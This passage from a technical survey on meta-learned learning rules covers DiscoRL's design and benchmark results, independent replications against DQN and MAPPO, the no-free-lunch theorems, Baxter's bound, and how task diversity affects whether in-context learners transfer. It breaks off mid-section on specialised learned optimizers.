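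$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{qp} + \sum_{x \in \{\pi,\,y,\,z\}} D\big(\hat x,\, x_\theta\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ stands in turn for each output with a learned target, $D$ is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\mathcal{L}_{qp}$ is the loss for $q$ and $p$.

Suppose an agent gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, and the meta-network sets a target of 0.7 and 0.3. A network normally produces such probabilities from one score per action. The derivative of $D(\hat\pi,\pi)$ with respect to each score is the current probability minus the target, here $-0.2$ for "left" and $0.2$ for "right". Gradient descent therefore raises the score for "left" and lowers the one for "right", and the gradient shrinks as the policy nears the target. LPG's $\hat\pi$ only controls whether the chosen action becomes more or less likely, whereas DiscoRL's target covers every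 action, including those the agent did not take.

The meta-network receives later predictions when it sets earlier targets, so it can learn to bootstrap. If one part of $y$ came to represent expected future reward, a target close to $r_t + \gamma\, y(s_{t+1})$ would make it learn as an ordinary value function does. The design does not require this, and the predictions that emerged also carry other information, such as how random the policy is about to become.

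### Learning the rule from a population of agents

To improve the meta-network, DiscoRL has to find out how its weights $\eta$ affect the agent's reward. It lets an agent make 20 updates, measures how good the resulting policy is, and backpropagates through all 20:

$$\nabla_\eta J \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \theta_{20}}{\partial \eta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta J(\theta_{20})\right].$$

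Here $\theta_{20}$ is the agent's parameters after the 20 updates, and $J$ is its expected return. The factor $\nabla_\theta J(\theta_{20})$ gives the direction to move the agent's parameters to increase its expected return. A hand-crafted policy-gradient method estimates this direction. The other factor converts it into a change in the meta-network's weights.

This is truncated backpropagation, so it has the short-horizon bias described earlier for learned optimizers. The return $J$ can include rewards far in the future, but it measures the agent as it is after 20 updates. An update that makes the agent explore more, and so helps it learn thousands of updates later, gets little credit.

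Many agents learn at once, each in its own environment and all using the same meta-network. DiscoRL repeatedly updates the meta-network with the average of their meta-gradients. It replaces each agent with a new one after 20 to 200 million steps, so the rule has to work for new agents as well as trained ones.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues produced two rules this way, naming each after its number of training environments. For Disco57, 128 agents played the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark, using 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours. For Disco103, 206 agents used 2,048 cores for 60 hours, or about 170 core-months, far less than the 4,000 TPU-months used for VeLO. The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game, as much experience as three ordinary full-length training runs on each game. Disco103's meta-network is small, with 754,778 parameters according to *disco-103*,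 Asystemoffields's PyTorch conversion of the released weights.

### Why the rule can run on an unfamiliar agent

The meta-network receives only predictions, rewards and episode endings. It never receives the agent's observation, which may be a screen, a line of text or a list of joint angles.

The meta-network doesn't take the agent's parameters as input. It sets targets for the agent's outputs, and backpropagation and Adam adjust the parameters to bring the outputs closer to those targets. The same meta-network can therefore train an agent with ten thousand parameters or a hundred million. A learned optimizer computes each parameter's update directly, which is why it needed the µP correction for wide layers.

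The number of actions is harder to handle, because both the policy and $z$ have an entry for every action. DiscoRL processes each action's entries with the same weights and averages across actions to summarize them, so it works with 3 actions or 18. LPG avoided the problem by taking only the probability of the chosen action as input.

The agent must produce all the outputs in the table above and choose its actions from a finite list. Using the rule on an existing agent requires adding these outputs to its network. Robots with continuous motor commands would need a different version of the rule or a list of preset commands.

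All this only ensures that the rule can run. Its targets may still be poor if rewards are much larger than in meta-training, or if the agent's predictions change at an unfamiliar pace. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested different reward sizes in *Catch*, a small game in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball. Disco103 reached at least 80 per cent of the possible improvement over random play when every reward was divided or multiplied by a thousand, partly because it carries memory between updates.

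### Results on familiar and new games

Disco57 reached an interquartile mean score of 13.86 on Atari, with each game scaled so that random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results, so a few extreme games can't dominate. By this measure, agents improved on random play by about 14 times as much as the human did. No published hand-crafted rule had scored higher, and Disco57 also took less computing time than MuZero, a strong method that plans ahead with a learned model of the game.

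The agents in this test started from random weights, but the Disco57 rule had been meta-learned on the same 57 games. The Atari score therefore measures how well a specialised rule can perform, and gives little evidence about whether the rule transfers to new environments.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues therefore tried Disco57 on benchmarks that had not been used in meta-training. On ProcGen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically, it beat the published methods they compared it with. On Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, it was competitive with other methods. On NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game, it would have taken third place in a 2021 competition, without rewards or subtasks designed for the game. The observations and actions in these games are very different from Atari's. The rule also worked on networks with many more parameters,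 and with more data, than meta-training had used.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues produced a new rule, Disco103, by adding ProcGen and the 30 three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30 to the meta-training set. Disco103 was about as good as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark they reported. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero's performance on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

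Part of this improvement is again specialisation, since ProcGen and DMLab-30 were now training tasks. Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban remained outside the training set, so gains on them are better evidence that a wider range of training environments produces a more general rule. Disco103 also used nearly twice as much computation, which might explain some of the difference, but Oh, Kemaev and colleagues report that performance rises with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments as well as with total experience.

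### What happened when parts were removed

The type of training environment mattered a great deal. When Oh, Kemaev and colleagues repeated meta-training with 57 grid worlds in place of the 57 Atari games, the resulting rule was much weaker on Atari. The number of environments is therefore not enough to predict how good a rule will be. LPG's results had already suggested this, since some of its toy worlds, the chains with delayed rewards, improved its Atari scores much more than others. The comparison between grid worlds and Atari does not separate the possible reasons. Atari differs from a grid world in its images, its longer games and the larger networks it requires, and the grid-world rule was also tested on games that the other rule had been meta-trained on.

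Removing the hand-designed value function $q$ also caused a substantial loss, which is evidence against the idea that meta-learning can do without human concepts. LPG had done better with its own predictions than with a value function, but that was on toy problems, and A2C still outperformed it on Atari. In DiscoRL the learned predictions supplement the value function. Asystemoffields lists advantages, which depend on a value estimate, among the inputs to the released rule.

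*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a commentary on the *Nature* paper, lists the agent's architecture, the form of the loss and the meta-training recipe as other parts that people designed. It also points out that the strongest evidence comes from games with discrete actions, which leaves robotics and other continuous control largely untested. DiscoRL learned how to set targets within a framework that people had built. Setting targets is still a much larger share of the algorithm than a learning rate or a loss coefficient.

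### Small agents and random environments

Meta-training on Atari takes a lot of computation and requires human-made games. In the independent project *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (November 2026) asked whether randomly generated neural networks could replace the games. In each generated environment, the state is a list of 32 numbers, the agent has four actions, and a random network determines how the state changes. Half of the reward penalises the agent for departing from a random strategy, and the other half is a random network's score for the next state.

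Many such environments would be pointless, so Gaspard kept only those in which Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, clearly beat both a constant action and a repeating pattern. He chose 16 of them and trained a new meta-network from scratch using DiscoRL's procedure. Training took 225 million agent steps, compared with roughly 34 billion for the best version of Disco57.

The trained rule did better than its untrained starting point on all 16 training environments, on four generated environments it had not seen, and on six standard tasks. In the four unseen environments, it closed an average of 96 per cent of the gap between random play and DQN. DQN still did better than the rule on all 16 training environments, perhaps partly because a closely related algorithm had been used to select them.

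Gaspard also ran the released Disco103 on the six standard tasks, one of the few independent comparisons of that rule with DQN. In Acrobot the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, and in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft. The other four tasks are Atari games. The scores are average returns over five agents after four million steps each, and higher is better.

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
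|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −227.1 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 47.4 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 178.1 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 281.9 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 189.5 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six games. The result on Seaquest could easily be chance, because the averages differ by only 52 and DQN's five agents had a standard deviation of 185. The most surprising result is on Breakout, where Disco103 did hardly better than a rule with random weights, although Breakout was one of the games DeepMind had meta-trained it on.

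An unfamiliar game therefore can't explain that failure, but the agents and their inputs were very different. DeepMind's Atari agents had large convolutional networks and received four screen images at a time. Gaspard's had two small layers of 64 units and received the console's memory as a list of 128 numbers. Gaspard's agents also trained for far less time, making four million decisions over about 16 million frames. DeepMind's test ran for 200 million steps, so Gaspard's agents got 2 per cent as much training if a step means a decision, or about 8 per cent if it means a frame. On Qbert, Disco103's score rose from 327 at half a million steps to 874 at four million, so a longer run might have changed some of the rankings.

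Two smaller differences favoured DQN. In Gaspard's final evaluation, DQN always took the action it rated highest, while agents trained by the learned rules sampled actions from their policies. Each method also used a single learning rate on all six tasks, 0.01 for the learned rules and 0.0003 for DQN, and 0.01 may not have suited Disco103 with such small networks.

These results show that the discovered rule's advantage over DQN depends on the circumstances. They do not contradict the Atari score of 13.86, which came from a very different set-up. On current evidence, a user with a small network and a few million steps has little reason to prefer Disco103.

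GREMLIN's own rule is harder to judge, since Gaspard had the resources for only one meta-training run. On Space Invaders, three of its five agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN, and the other two scored 19 and 34. These results vary too much to tell whether more training or more varied environments would close the gap.

### Small tasks and the role of old experience

Luo compared Disco103 with DQN, A2C and PPO on other small tasks, and the ranking again varied by task. In a version of *Catch* that never resets, Disco103 achieved 94 per cent of the possible improvement in reward rate over random play, compared with 77 for DQN and less than 1 for A2C. On a tracking task, DQN scored 96 and Disco103 scored 73. On *DeepSea*, where a reward lies at the end of a long sequence of correct moves, Disco103, A2C and DQN solved most runs up to a depth of 12, but PPO did so only up to 8.

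One of these comparisons shows how easily the experimental set-up can determine which algorithm does better. Luo trained agents on *Catch* and then reversed the effect of their actions, so that they had to relearn the controls. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, scoring 0.52 higher on average on a scale where random play is 0 and the best possible play is 1.

But both methods learn partly from a replay buffer, and experience stored before the reversal trains them on the wrong controls. DQN led by 0.09 when Luo gave both buffers the same capacity, and by 0.32 when he emptied them at the reversal. Disco103 had seemed to adapt well because its buffer discarded old data sooner, and DQN's buffer can be set to do the same. The buffer is not part of either update rule, so a fair test of the rules has to hold it constant.

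Disco103 did have an advantage when Luo reversed the actions in a miniature version of *Breakout*. Its score went from 9.8 before the change to 8.8 at the end of training, while A2C and PPO ended at about 5.3. Disco103 had clearly learned this version of the game, which suggests that the inputs or the small networks caused its poor results on *Breakout* in Gaspard's test, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

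### Learning alongside other agents

Disco103 was meta-trained only in environments with a single learning agent. When two agents learn together, each one's environment keeps changing as the other learns. Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 in such teams in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* and compared it with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents. On three standard tasks, Disco103 transferred directly did worse than MAPPO in all 24 paired runs.

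A team's score can hide what each member has learned, so Luo and Li also swapped partners. Let $J(F,P)$ be the average return when learner $F$ plays with partner $P$, with subscript 0 for an untrained policy and $T$ for a trained one. The team's improvement splits into

$$\underbrace{J(F_T,P_0)-J(F_0,P_0)}_{\text{learner alone}} \;+\; \underbrace{J(F_0,P_T)-J(F_0,P_0)}_{\text{partner alone}} \;+\; \text{what only the trained pair achieves}.$$

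In a navigation task where agents had to reach separate goals, a team with Disco103 improved by 1.07 after about 131,000 steps. The learner's own contribution was $-0.12$, meaning that it did slightly worse with the original partner than it had before training. The team's improvement therefore came from the partner getting better and the two adjusting to each other. With ten other partners, the learner's change was close to zero.

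This loss of skill did not last. After about a million steps, Disco103 had a slightly higher team return than MAPPO (1.83 against 1.74), and it also improved more with unfamiliar partners. But the return includes credit for getting near a goal, and MAPPO's teams completed the task much more often, in 95 per cent of episodes compared with 68 per cent for Disco103. With unfamiliar partners, the figures were 95 per cent for MAPPO and 46 per cent for Disco103.

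Disco103's best result came in *Overcooked*, where two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score by delivering soup. With the partner each had trained with, MAPPO scored 18.5 and Disco103 only 2.8. With ten unfamiliar partners, MAPPO dropped to 3.0 while Disco103 scored 10.0. Luo and Li attribute this to MAPPO's agents having learned rigid routes that suited their own partner. With unfamiliar partners, the two cooks blocked each other in 28 per cent of time steps under MAPPO, compared with 13 per cent under Disco103.

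Before any training, both learners scored about 13 with the unfamiliar partners, so training made both of them worse. Several of those partners could cook by themselves, and an untrained agent that wanders about leaves them mostly undisturbed. With two partners that followed a fixed, competent script, untrained learners scored about 64. After training, Disco103 scored 47 and MAPPO 11. Disco103 coordinated better than MAPPO, mainly by getting in the way less, but it had barely learned to cook.

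The advantage also depended on how the partner learned. In the runs above, both agents learned from the games they played together. When the partner learned in a separate copy of the kitchen, Disco103's score with unfamiliar cooks fell by 8.7 during training, about as much as MAPPO's, which fell by 9.2. In a flocking task where one agent shelters the other from the wind, Disco103 learned much less when its partner learned in a separate copy of the task, while MAPPO did about equally well in both cases.

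Short training budgets limit these comparisons even more than they did Gaspard's test. The longest runs had about a million steps, while the shortest training lifetime in DiscoRL was 20 million, so the runs covered little more than the opening phase of learning in meta-training. The two methods also used different networks, value estimates and replay, and Luo and Li acknowledge that they compared complete systems. Poor settings are less likely to explain Disco103's weaker results. Luo and Li searched nine combinations of learning rate and exploration strength for each method on the navigation and flocking tasks, and the best settings hardly changed Disco103's results and helped MAPPO somewhat more.

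Luo and Li also tested OPEN, a learned optimizer for reinforcement learning. Its comparison with MAPPO is cleaner because both use the same PPO agent, with only Adam replaced. In *Overcooked*, OPEN scored 0.1 with its own partner, and its score fell by 6.6 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 9.8 for MAPPO and 3.4 for Disco103. This suggests that a rule can look better with unfamiliar partners partly because it has learned less. But Disco103 learned more than OPEN and still lost less, so weak learning can't fully explain the smaller drops.

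## What decides whether a learned learner transfers?

Learned optimizers trained some unfamiliar networks well and diverged on others, and Disco103's results on unfamiliar games were just as mixed. Part of the reason is that, mathematically, no learning algorithm can be best for every conceivable task. How much this limit matters depends on which tasks people actually face.

### No free lunch

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, all learning algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. David Wolpert published the theorem for supervised learning in 1996, and in 1997 he and William Macready published one for search, which includes optimization.

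Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with a learner that predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on earlier days. Three days have eight possible histories. The table shows how many mistakes two learners make, one that expects each day to repeat the day before and one that expects the opposite. Both guess T on the first day.

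| History | Expects a repeat | Expects a change |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Both learners make 12 mistakes in total. Each predicts one history perfectly, makes one mistake on each of three histories, makes two mistakes on each of another three, and gets one history completely wrong. The same is true of all 128 possible learners.

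For search, Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the expected performance of an algorithm $A$ as a sum over problems:

$$\sum_f P(f)\,\Phi(f, A).$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability of meeting problem $f$, and $\Phi(f,A)$ is how well $A$ does on it after trying a fixed number of new points. The theorem is that the unweighted sum $\sum_f \Phi(f,A)$ is the same for every $A$. Averaged equally over all problems, an algorithm that moves downhill finds low points no better than one that moves uphill. A learned rule that beats its rivals on the meta-training tasks must therefore do worse than them on other problems, but those problems may never arise in practice.

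Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that weighting all problems equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all eight oatmeal histories are equally likely, the two possible outcomes on the third day are equally likely whatever happened on the first two. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years but, under a uniform average, is just as likely to be green as blue tomorrow.

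Real data have much more structure than uniformly random data. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure structure by compressibility, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A uniformly random string has at most one chance in 512 of being compressible by ten bits or more, whereas real datasets compress a great deal. Real datasets also seem to share some structure. When Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into images, networks designed for photographs still learned from them.

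Wolpert agrees that $P(f)$, the distribution over problems, is uneven. He objects that a preference for compressible data is itself an assumption about $P(f)$, and that knowing $P(f)$ is uneven is not enough to work out which algorithm it favours. In his example, Professor Smith's search algorithms have beaten Professor Jones's on most problems so far, but without some assumption about $P(f)$, nothing follows about the next problem. If Smith's algorithm is a learned optimizer and Jones's is Adam, this is the problem of transfer. The theorems allow transfer, but any argument for it must include a claim about how new tasks resemble old ones.

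### What Baxter's model guarantees

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, made the simplest such claim, that old and new tasks come from the same probability distribution $Q$. His learner has to choose a hypothesis space $H$, the set of functions it will consider when it meets a new task. In handwriting recognition, for example, it might settle on functions that ignore small rotations, which helps with every letter. A good $H$ contains an accurate function for most tasks, so Baxter measures its quality by

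$$\mathrm{er}_Q(H) = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim Q}\Big[\inf_{h \in H} \mathrm{er}_P(h)\Big],$$

the average over tasks $P$ of the lowest error that any function in $H$ can achieve. The learner cannot compute this. It sees only $n$ tasks with $m$ examples each, from which it can compute the average lowest error on those examples, $\hat{\mathrm{er}}(H)$. Baxter proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $H$ available to the learner satisfies $\mathrm{er}_Q(H) \le \hat{\mathrm{er}}(H) + \varepsilon$, provided that

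$$n \ge \frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8\,C}{\delta}, \qquad m \ge \frac{256}{n\,\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8\,C_n}{\delta},$$

and both are at least $64/\varepsilon^2$. $C$ counts how many noticeably different spaces the learner can choose from, and $C_n$ counts the noticeably different ways to pick a space and then one function from it for each of the $n$ tasks.

The number of tasks has to grow with the variety of biases the learner could adopt. More tasks also reduce the number of examples needed from each. When the learner chooses a set of neural network features, Baxter's bound on $m$, the number of examples per task, grows as $a + b/n$. Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $a$ is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and $b$ measures the complexity of the possible feature sets. If $a = 100$ and $b = 10{,}000$, the bound, leaving out constants,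 is 10,100 examples for a single task and 200 per task for 100 tasks. Baxter also mentions an experiment in which he and Bartlett trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

The bound is far too pessimistic to use for planning. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it requires about 130,000 tasks even if all the available spaces are practically the same ($C = 1$). The guarantee also covers only the average over tasks, so if the average lowest error is at most 0.05, up to one new task in ten could still have a lowest error of 0.5.

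A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes the training tasks are a random sample of the tasks to come. If new tasks follow another distribution, in which no task is more than $c$ times as likely as under $Q$, the average error can be up to $c$ times as large. If some of the new tasks had no chance of appearing in training, no finite $c$ exists, so the guarantee fails and any transfer needs another explanation. This was the case for the parabola of curvature 6 when the step size was learned on curvatures from 1 to 4, and it is the case for training a language model with an optimizer meta-trained on tiny images.

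### From memorising tasks to learning new ones

Transfer may depend partly on the diversity of the training tasks. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a Transformer to classify images in context. It received labelled examples one after another and predicted the label of each new image. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied the images by a different random matrix and shuffled the ten labels differently. A scrambled 7 might be labelled 2 in one task, and a differently scrambled 7 might be labelled 5 in the next.

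Its behaviour went through three phases as the number of training tasks rose. With few tasks, it memorised them all, predicting well from the first image and not improving with more examples. With more tasks, it needed some examples to identify the task, and it improved only on training tasks. The LSTM of Younger and colleagues, with its four-digit code for 16 functions, was in this phase. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it began to learn tasks it had never seen. It also learned to classify the clothing images in Fashion MNIST, matching a Transformer meta-trained on clothing.

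The table gives the accuracy in per cent after 99 examples, with meta-training on MNIST. Guessing would score about 10.

| Learner | Built-in structure | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | gradient descent | 70.3 | 50.8 | 14.8 |
| MAML | gradient descent | 53.7 | 48.4 | 17.4 |
| LSTM | almost none | 25.4 | 28.1 | 12.1 |
| Transformer | almost none | 73.7 | 62.2 | 19.4 |
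| VSML | symmetry | 79.0 | 68.5 | 24.1 |

SGD updated its network once after each example, so the table does not show how well SGD would do with repeated passes over the data. The LSTM probably did badly because it had too little memory. Kirsch and colleagues found that the size of a network's working memory was a better predictor of its ability to learn than its number of parameters, presumably because an in-context learner has to store everything it has learned about a task in that memory.

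Adding tasks can also slow training. The loss often stayed almost flat for a long time, about 35,000 steps in one run, before it dropped. More tasks lengthened this plateau, and with small batches some networks never left it within the 50,000 steps allowed. Using the same label order for part of every batch removed the plateau. The network memorised that easy case first and then learned the general method.

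### A threshold in regression

Images make it hard to tell what a network has learned. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies a regression problem whose best answers are known. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights $w$, and each example is a random input $x$ with the output $y = w^\top x$ plus noise. A Transformer sees up to 16 examples and predicts the next output. Raventós and colleagues trained it on a fixed set of $M$ tasks and then tested it on new ones.

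If future tasks all come from the training set, the best strategy is to average the known weight lists according to how well each explains the examples:

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i^\top x_j)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If a task can be any list of weights drawn from a normal distribution, the best strategy is ridge regression, a standard formula that uses only the examples:

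$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs seen so far. The Transformer behaved like the first formula and failed on new tasks when it was trained on few tasks, but came close to ridge regression when it was trained on many. The change occurred between $2^{14}$ (16,384) and $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks. Longer training on the same tasks moved the network further towards memorising if the number of tasks was below this threshold, and towards ridge regression if it was above.

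The second effect is surprising because the averaging formula always has the lower training loss. Above the threshold, the network transfers only because it fails to minimise the outer loop's objective. Raventós and colleagues suggest that something in ordinary training favours the simpler solution, but do not identify it. More weight decay lowered the threshold, but predictions also got worse.

The threshold rose only to about $2^{15}$ for 16 weights and $2^{16}$ for 32, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights. This is encouraging for transfer because the training tasks don't have to cover the whole space.

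Among small networks, extra capacity raised the threshold. But in the image experiments of Kirsch and colleagues, a network had to be large enough before it could learn new tasks at all. The two findings are compatible if a learner needs a certain size to carry out a general method and any size beyond that makes memorising easier. Celo2 worked better with eight units per layer than with four or 32, which fits this pattern, though a single comparison on one language model is weak support.

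### Later work on diversity

Generality can also be temporary. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small Transformers on sequences from $K$ Markov chains, random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. They found two thresholds in $K$. Below the first, the network memorised the training chains. Between the two, it learned to predict new chains but later lost this ability and memorised the training chains. Above the second, they expect generality to last indefinitely.

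They attribute the first threshold to a race between two circuits inside the network, and the second to the network's limited capacity to store chains. The general phase lasted longer as $K$ approached the second threshold $K_2$, roughly in proportion to $1/(K_2-K)^2$. Raventós and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall below their threshold. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar sequence for documents generated from hidden topics. The general solution appears first, lasts longer when there are more topics, and is then replaced by a specialised one. The last version of a rule meta-trained on a limited set of tasks may therefore not transfer best, which is a reason to test the rule on held-out tasks throughout training.

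The number of tasks matters less if they are all alike. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) repeated the regression experiment with ten weights, treating each task as a point on a sphere. It drew the training tasks from a cap around one pole and varied the cap's size. The Transformer did well only on tasks inside the cap when the cap reached less than about 120 degrees from the pole. With larger caps, it did equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. Noise in the outputs raised this threshold to about 135 degrees.

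This is less extreme than it sounds, because in ten dimensions a cap of 120 degrees covers about 94 per cent of the sphere. But the network was clearly doing more than looking up the nearest training task. For a task at the opposite pole, the nearest training task is 60 degrees away, and using it would give the same average squared error as always predicting zero. Networks trained on 45-degree caps, which cover less than 1 per cent of the sphere, also did somewhat better outside the cap than such a lookup would.

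Two other papers also suggest that diversity matters. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the transition persists when the training tasks have structure, and that its position does not depend on the test tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that diverse training can produce success on tasks that had zero probability in training, in a model where tasks lie in low-dimensional subspaces. This result goes beyond Baxter's guarantee because it assumes more about how tasks are related.

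New tasks in all these regression experiments are still linear functions, and those in the Markov chain experiments are still Markov chains. A different task is much harder to define for a learned optimizer. Switching to another image dataset may barely change the updates a network needs, while changing the network's width may change them more. Raventós and colleagues raise the same difficulty for language, where nobody knows how to divide text into tasks and count them.

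### Rules that cannot tell inputs apart

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues needed thousands of shuffled tasks to teach their Transformer that the order of pixels and labels carries no meaning. A designer can instead build this indifference to order into the learner. VSML, an earlier in-context learner by Kirsch and Schmidhuber, uses many copies of one small recurrent network that share weights, so no learned weight is specific to a particular pixel or label.

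Such a learner has a symmetry, which means that shuffling the labels in all the examples shuffles its predictions in the same way. Before the first example arrives, there is nothing to shuffle, so the ten predicted probabilities must stay the same under every reordering, which is only possible if each is 0.1. The learner therefore starts every task by guessing, and any better prediction has to come from the examples. It cannot memorise that a bright pixel in one corner means a 7, because it has no way to single out that pixel or that label. The symmetry lets it handle all 3,628,800 orders of ten labels without training on any of them.

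In the table above, VSML beat the Transformer on all three datasets. But the designer must know which differences are irrelevant. A learner that ignores pixel order also cannot learn during meta-training that neighbouring pixels tend to belong together, which would help with photographs.

Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to agents by sharing one small network across all pairs of observations and actions. An ordinary recurrent agent can memorise during meta-training that its third action is "jump". The symmetric agent has to find out what each action does, so it can keep learning when the order or number of actions changes. DiscoRL treats actions in a similar way.

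Symmetry only prevents a learned learner from memorising things that depend on position. The 39-input learned optimizer also applies the same network to every parameter and cannot tell parameters apart by position, yet it diverged on wide networks. It had adapted to the typical effect of an update, and symmetry doesn't prevent this because reordering the parameters leaves that effect unchanged.

### Choosing the training tasks

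DiscoRL learned a much better rule for Atari from 57 Atari games than from 57 grid worlds, so it matters which tasks the outer loop uses. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, let an algorithm choose them. Their method, GROOVE, meta-trains a rule of the same design as LPG on generated environments and returns more often to those with high regret:

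$$\mathrm{regret}(e) = J_e(\text{agent trained by A2C}) - J_e(\text{agent trained by the learned rule}),$$

where $J_e$ is the return in environment $e$. Choosing the environments where the learned rule scores lowest would fill the training set with impossible ones. In an impossible environment A2C fails as well, so the regret is about zero. High regret marks environments where the learned rule does badly although a hand-crafted rule shows that an agent can do better. The resulting rules carried over to unseen environments better than LPG did.

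The parabolas show the effect of such a choice. With curvatures spread evenly between 1 and 4, a step size of about 0.33 gave the best average result after one step. For each curvature, some step size reaches the minimum in one step, so a rule's regret is the distance from the minimum that remains after that step. A designer who kept adding the curvatures with the highest regret would push the step size towards 0.4, which minimizes the highest regret. Neither value works at curvature 6, which the generator never produces. GROOVE is also limited by A2C, the hand-crafted rule it uses for comparison, because the comparison can't show that learning is possible where A2C learns nothing.

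Another approach is to make new tasks resemble the training tasks. In *POP*, Kobiolka, Frey and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer to choose step sizes for gradient descent on millions of random two-dimensional functions. Before applying it to a new function, they rescale the function's inputs and outputs to the ranges used in training and adjust the gradients to match. When this scaling is exact, it turns all parabolas on the same interval into one parabola, so the failure at curvature 6 disappears.

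POP beat tuned versions of Adam and gradient descent on unseen functions from its own training distribution. Kobiolka and colleagues report that it also beat both optimizers on 43 standard test functions with up to six dimensions. POP has to know the range of every input in advance, and it estimates the range of the outputs from ten random points. Both are reasonable for a test function, but the weights of a language model have no natural bounds.

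### Do in-context learners rediscover gradient descent?

Transfer would be easier to understand if training on diverse tasks led networks to a familiar general method. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, argued that it does. For a linear model that starts with all weights at zero, one gradient step of size $\alpha$ on the squared error gives

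$$w = \alpha \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \text{so the prediction for a new input } x' \text{ is}\quad \alpha \sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x').$$

A simplified attention layer computes a sum of the same form, $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q)$, where each example supplies a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and the new input supplies a query $q$. With $k_i = x_i$, $v_i = \alpha y_i$ and $q = x'$, the layer performs exactly one step of gradient descent, and a stack of layers can perform several. Von Oswald and colleagues also found that such simplified networks, when trained on regression, made nearly the same predictions as gradient descent.

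Ordinary Transformers don't necessarily do this. In the same year, Raventós and colleagues thought that more experiments were needed to show that trained Transformers match the proposed constructions. Their networks' predictions approached those of ridge regression, but many procedures produce the same predictions, so we can't tell from the predictions which procedure the networks use.

As Goddard and colleagues note, Fu and colleagues argued in 2024 that Transformers must be using second-order methods, which take curvature into account. These methods differ most from gradient descent when curvature varies a lot. On the parabolas with curvatures up to 100, ten gradient steps left most of the distance to the minimum still to cover on the flattest one, so a ten-layer network taking one such step per layer would predict poorly. A second-order method can remove the error in all directions at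 once if it knows the exact curvatures.

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits inside their Transformers and found that different networks used different methods. Some predicted an unfamiliar Markov chain by finding earlier occurrences of the current state and counting what had followed them, without computing a gradient. Networks that had memorised the training chains used a different circuit to identify which of those chains they were seeing. The method a network learns seems to depend on the type of task and the number of tasks it was trained on. Networks can also learn gradient descent, and the best evidence for this comes from linear regression. A general in-context learner may therefore transfer less widely than gradient descent does.

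### The case for specialised rules

Kristiansen, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Narrowing the Focus*, conclude from the trouble with general learned optimizers that specialised ones are a better aim. They chose fine-tuning, where runs are short and the starting networks are similar. For each layer $l$, their optimizer, L3RS, blends the directions proposed by SGD and Adam:

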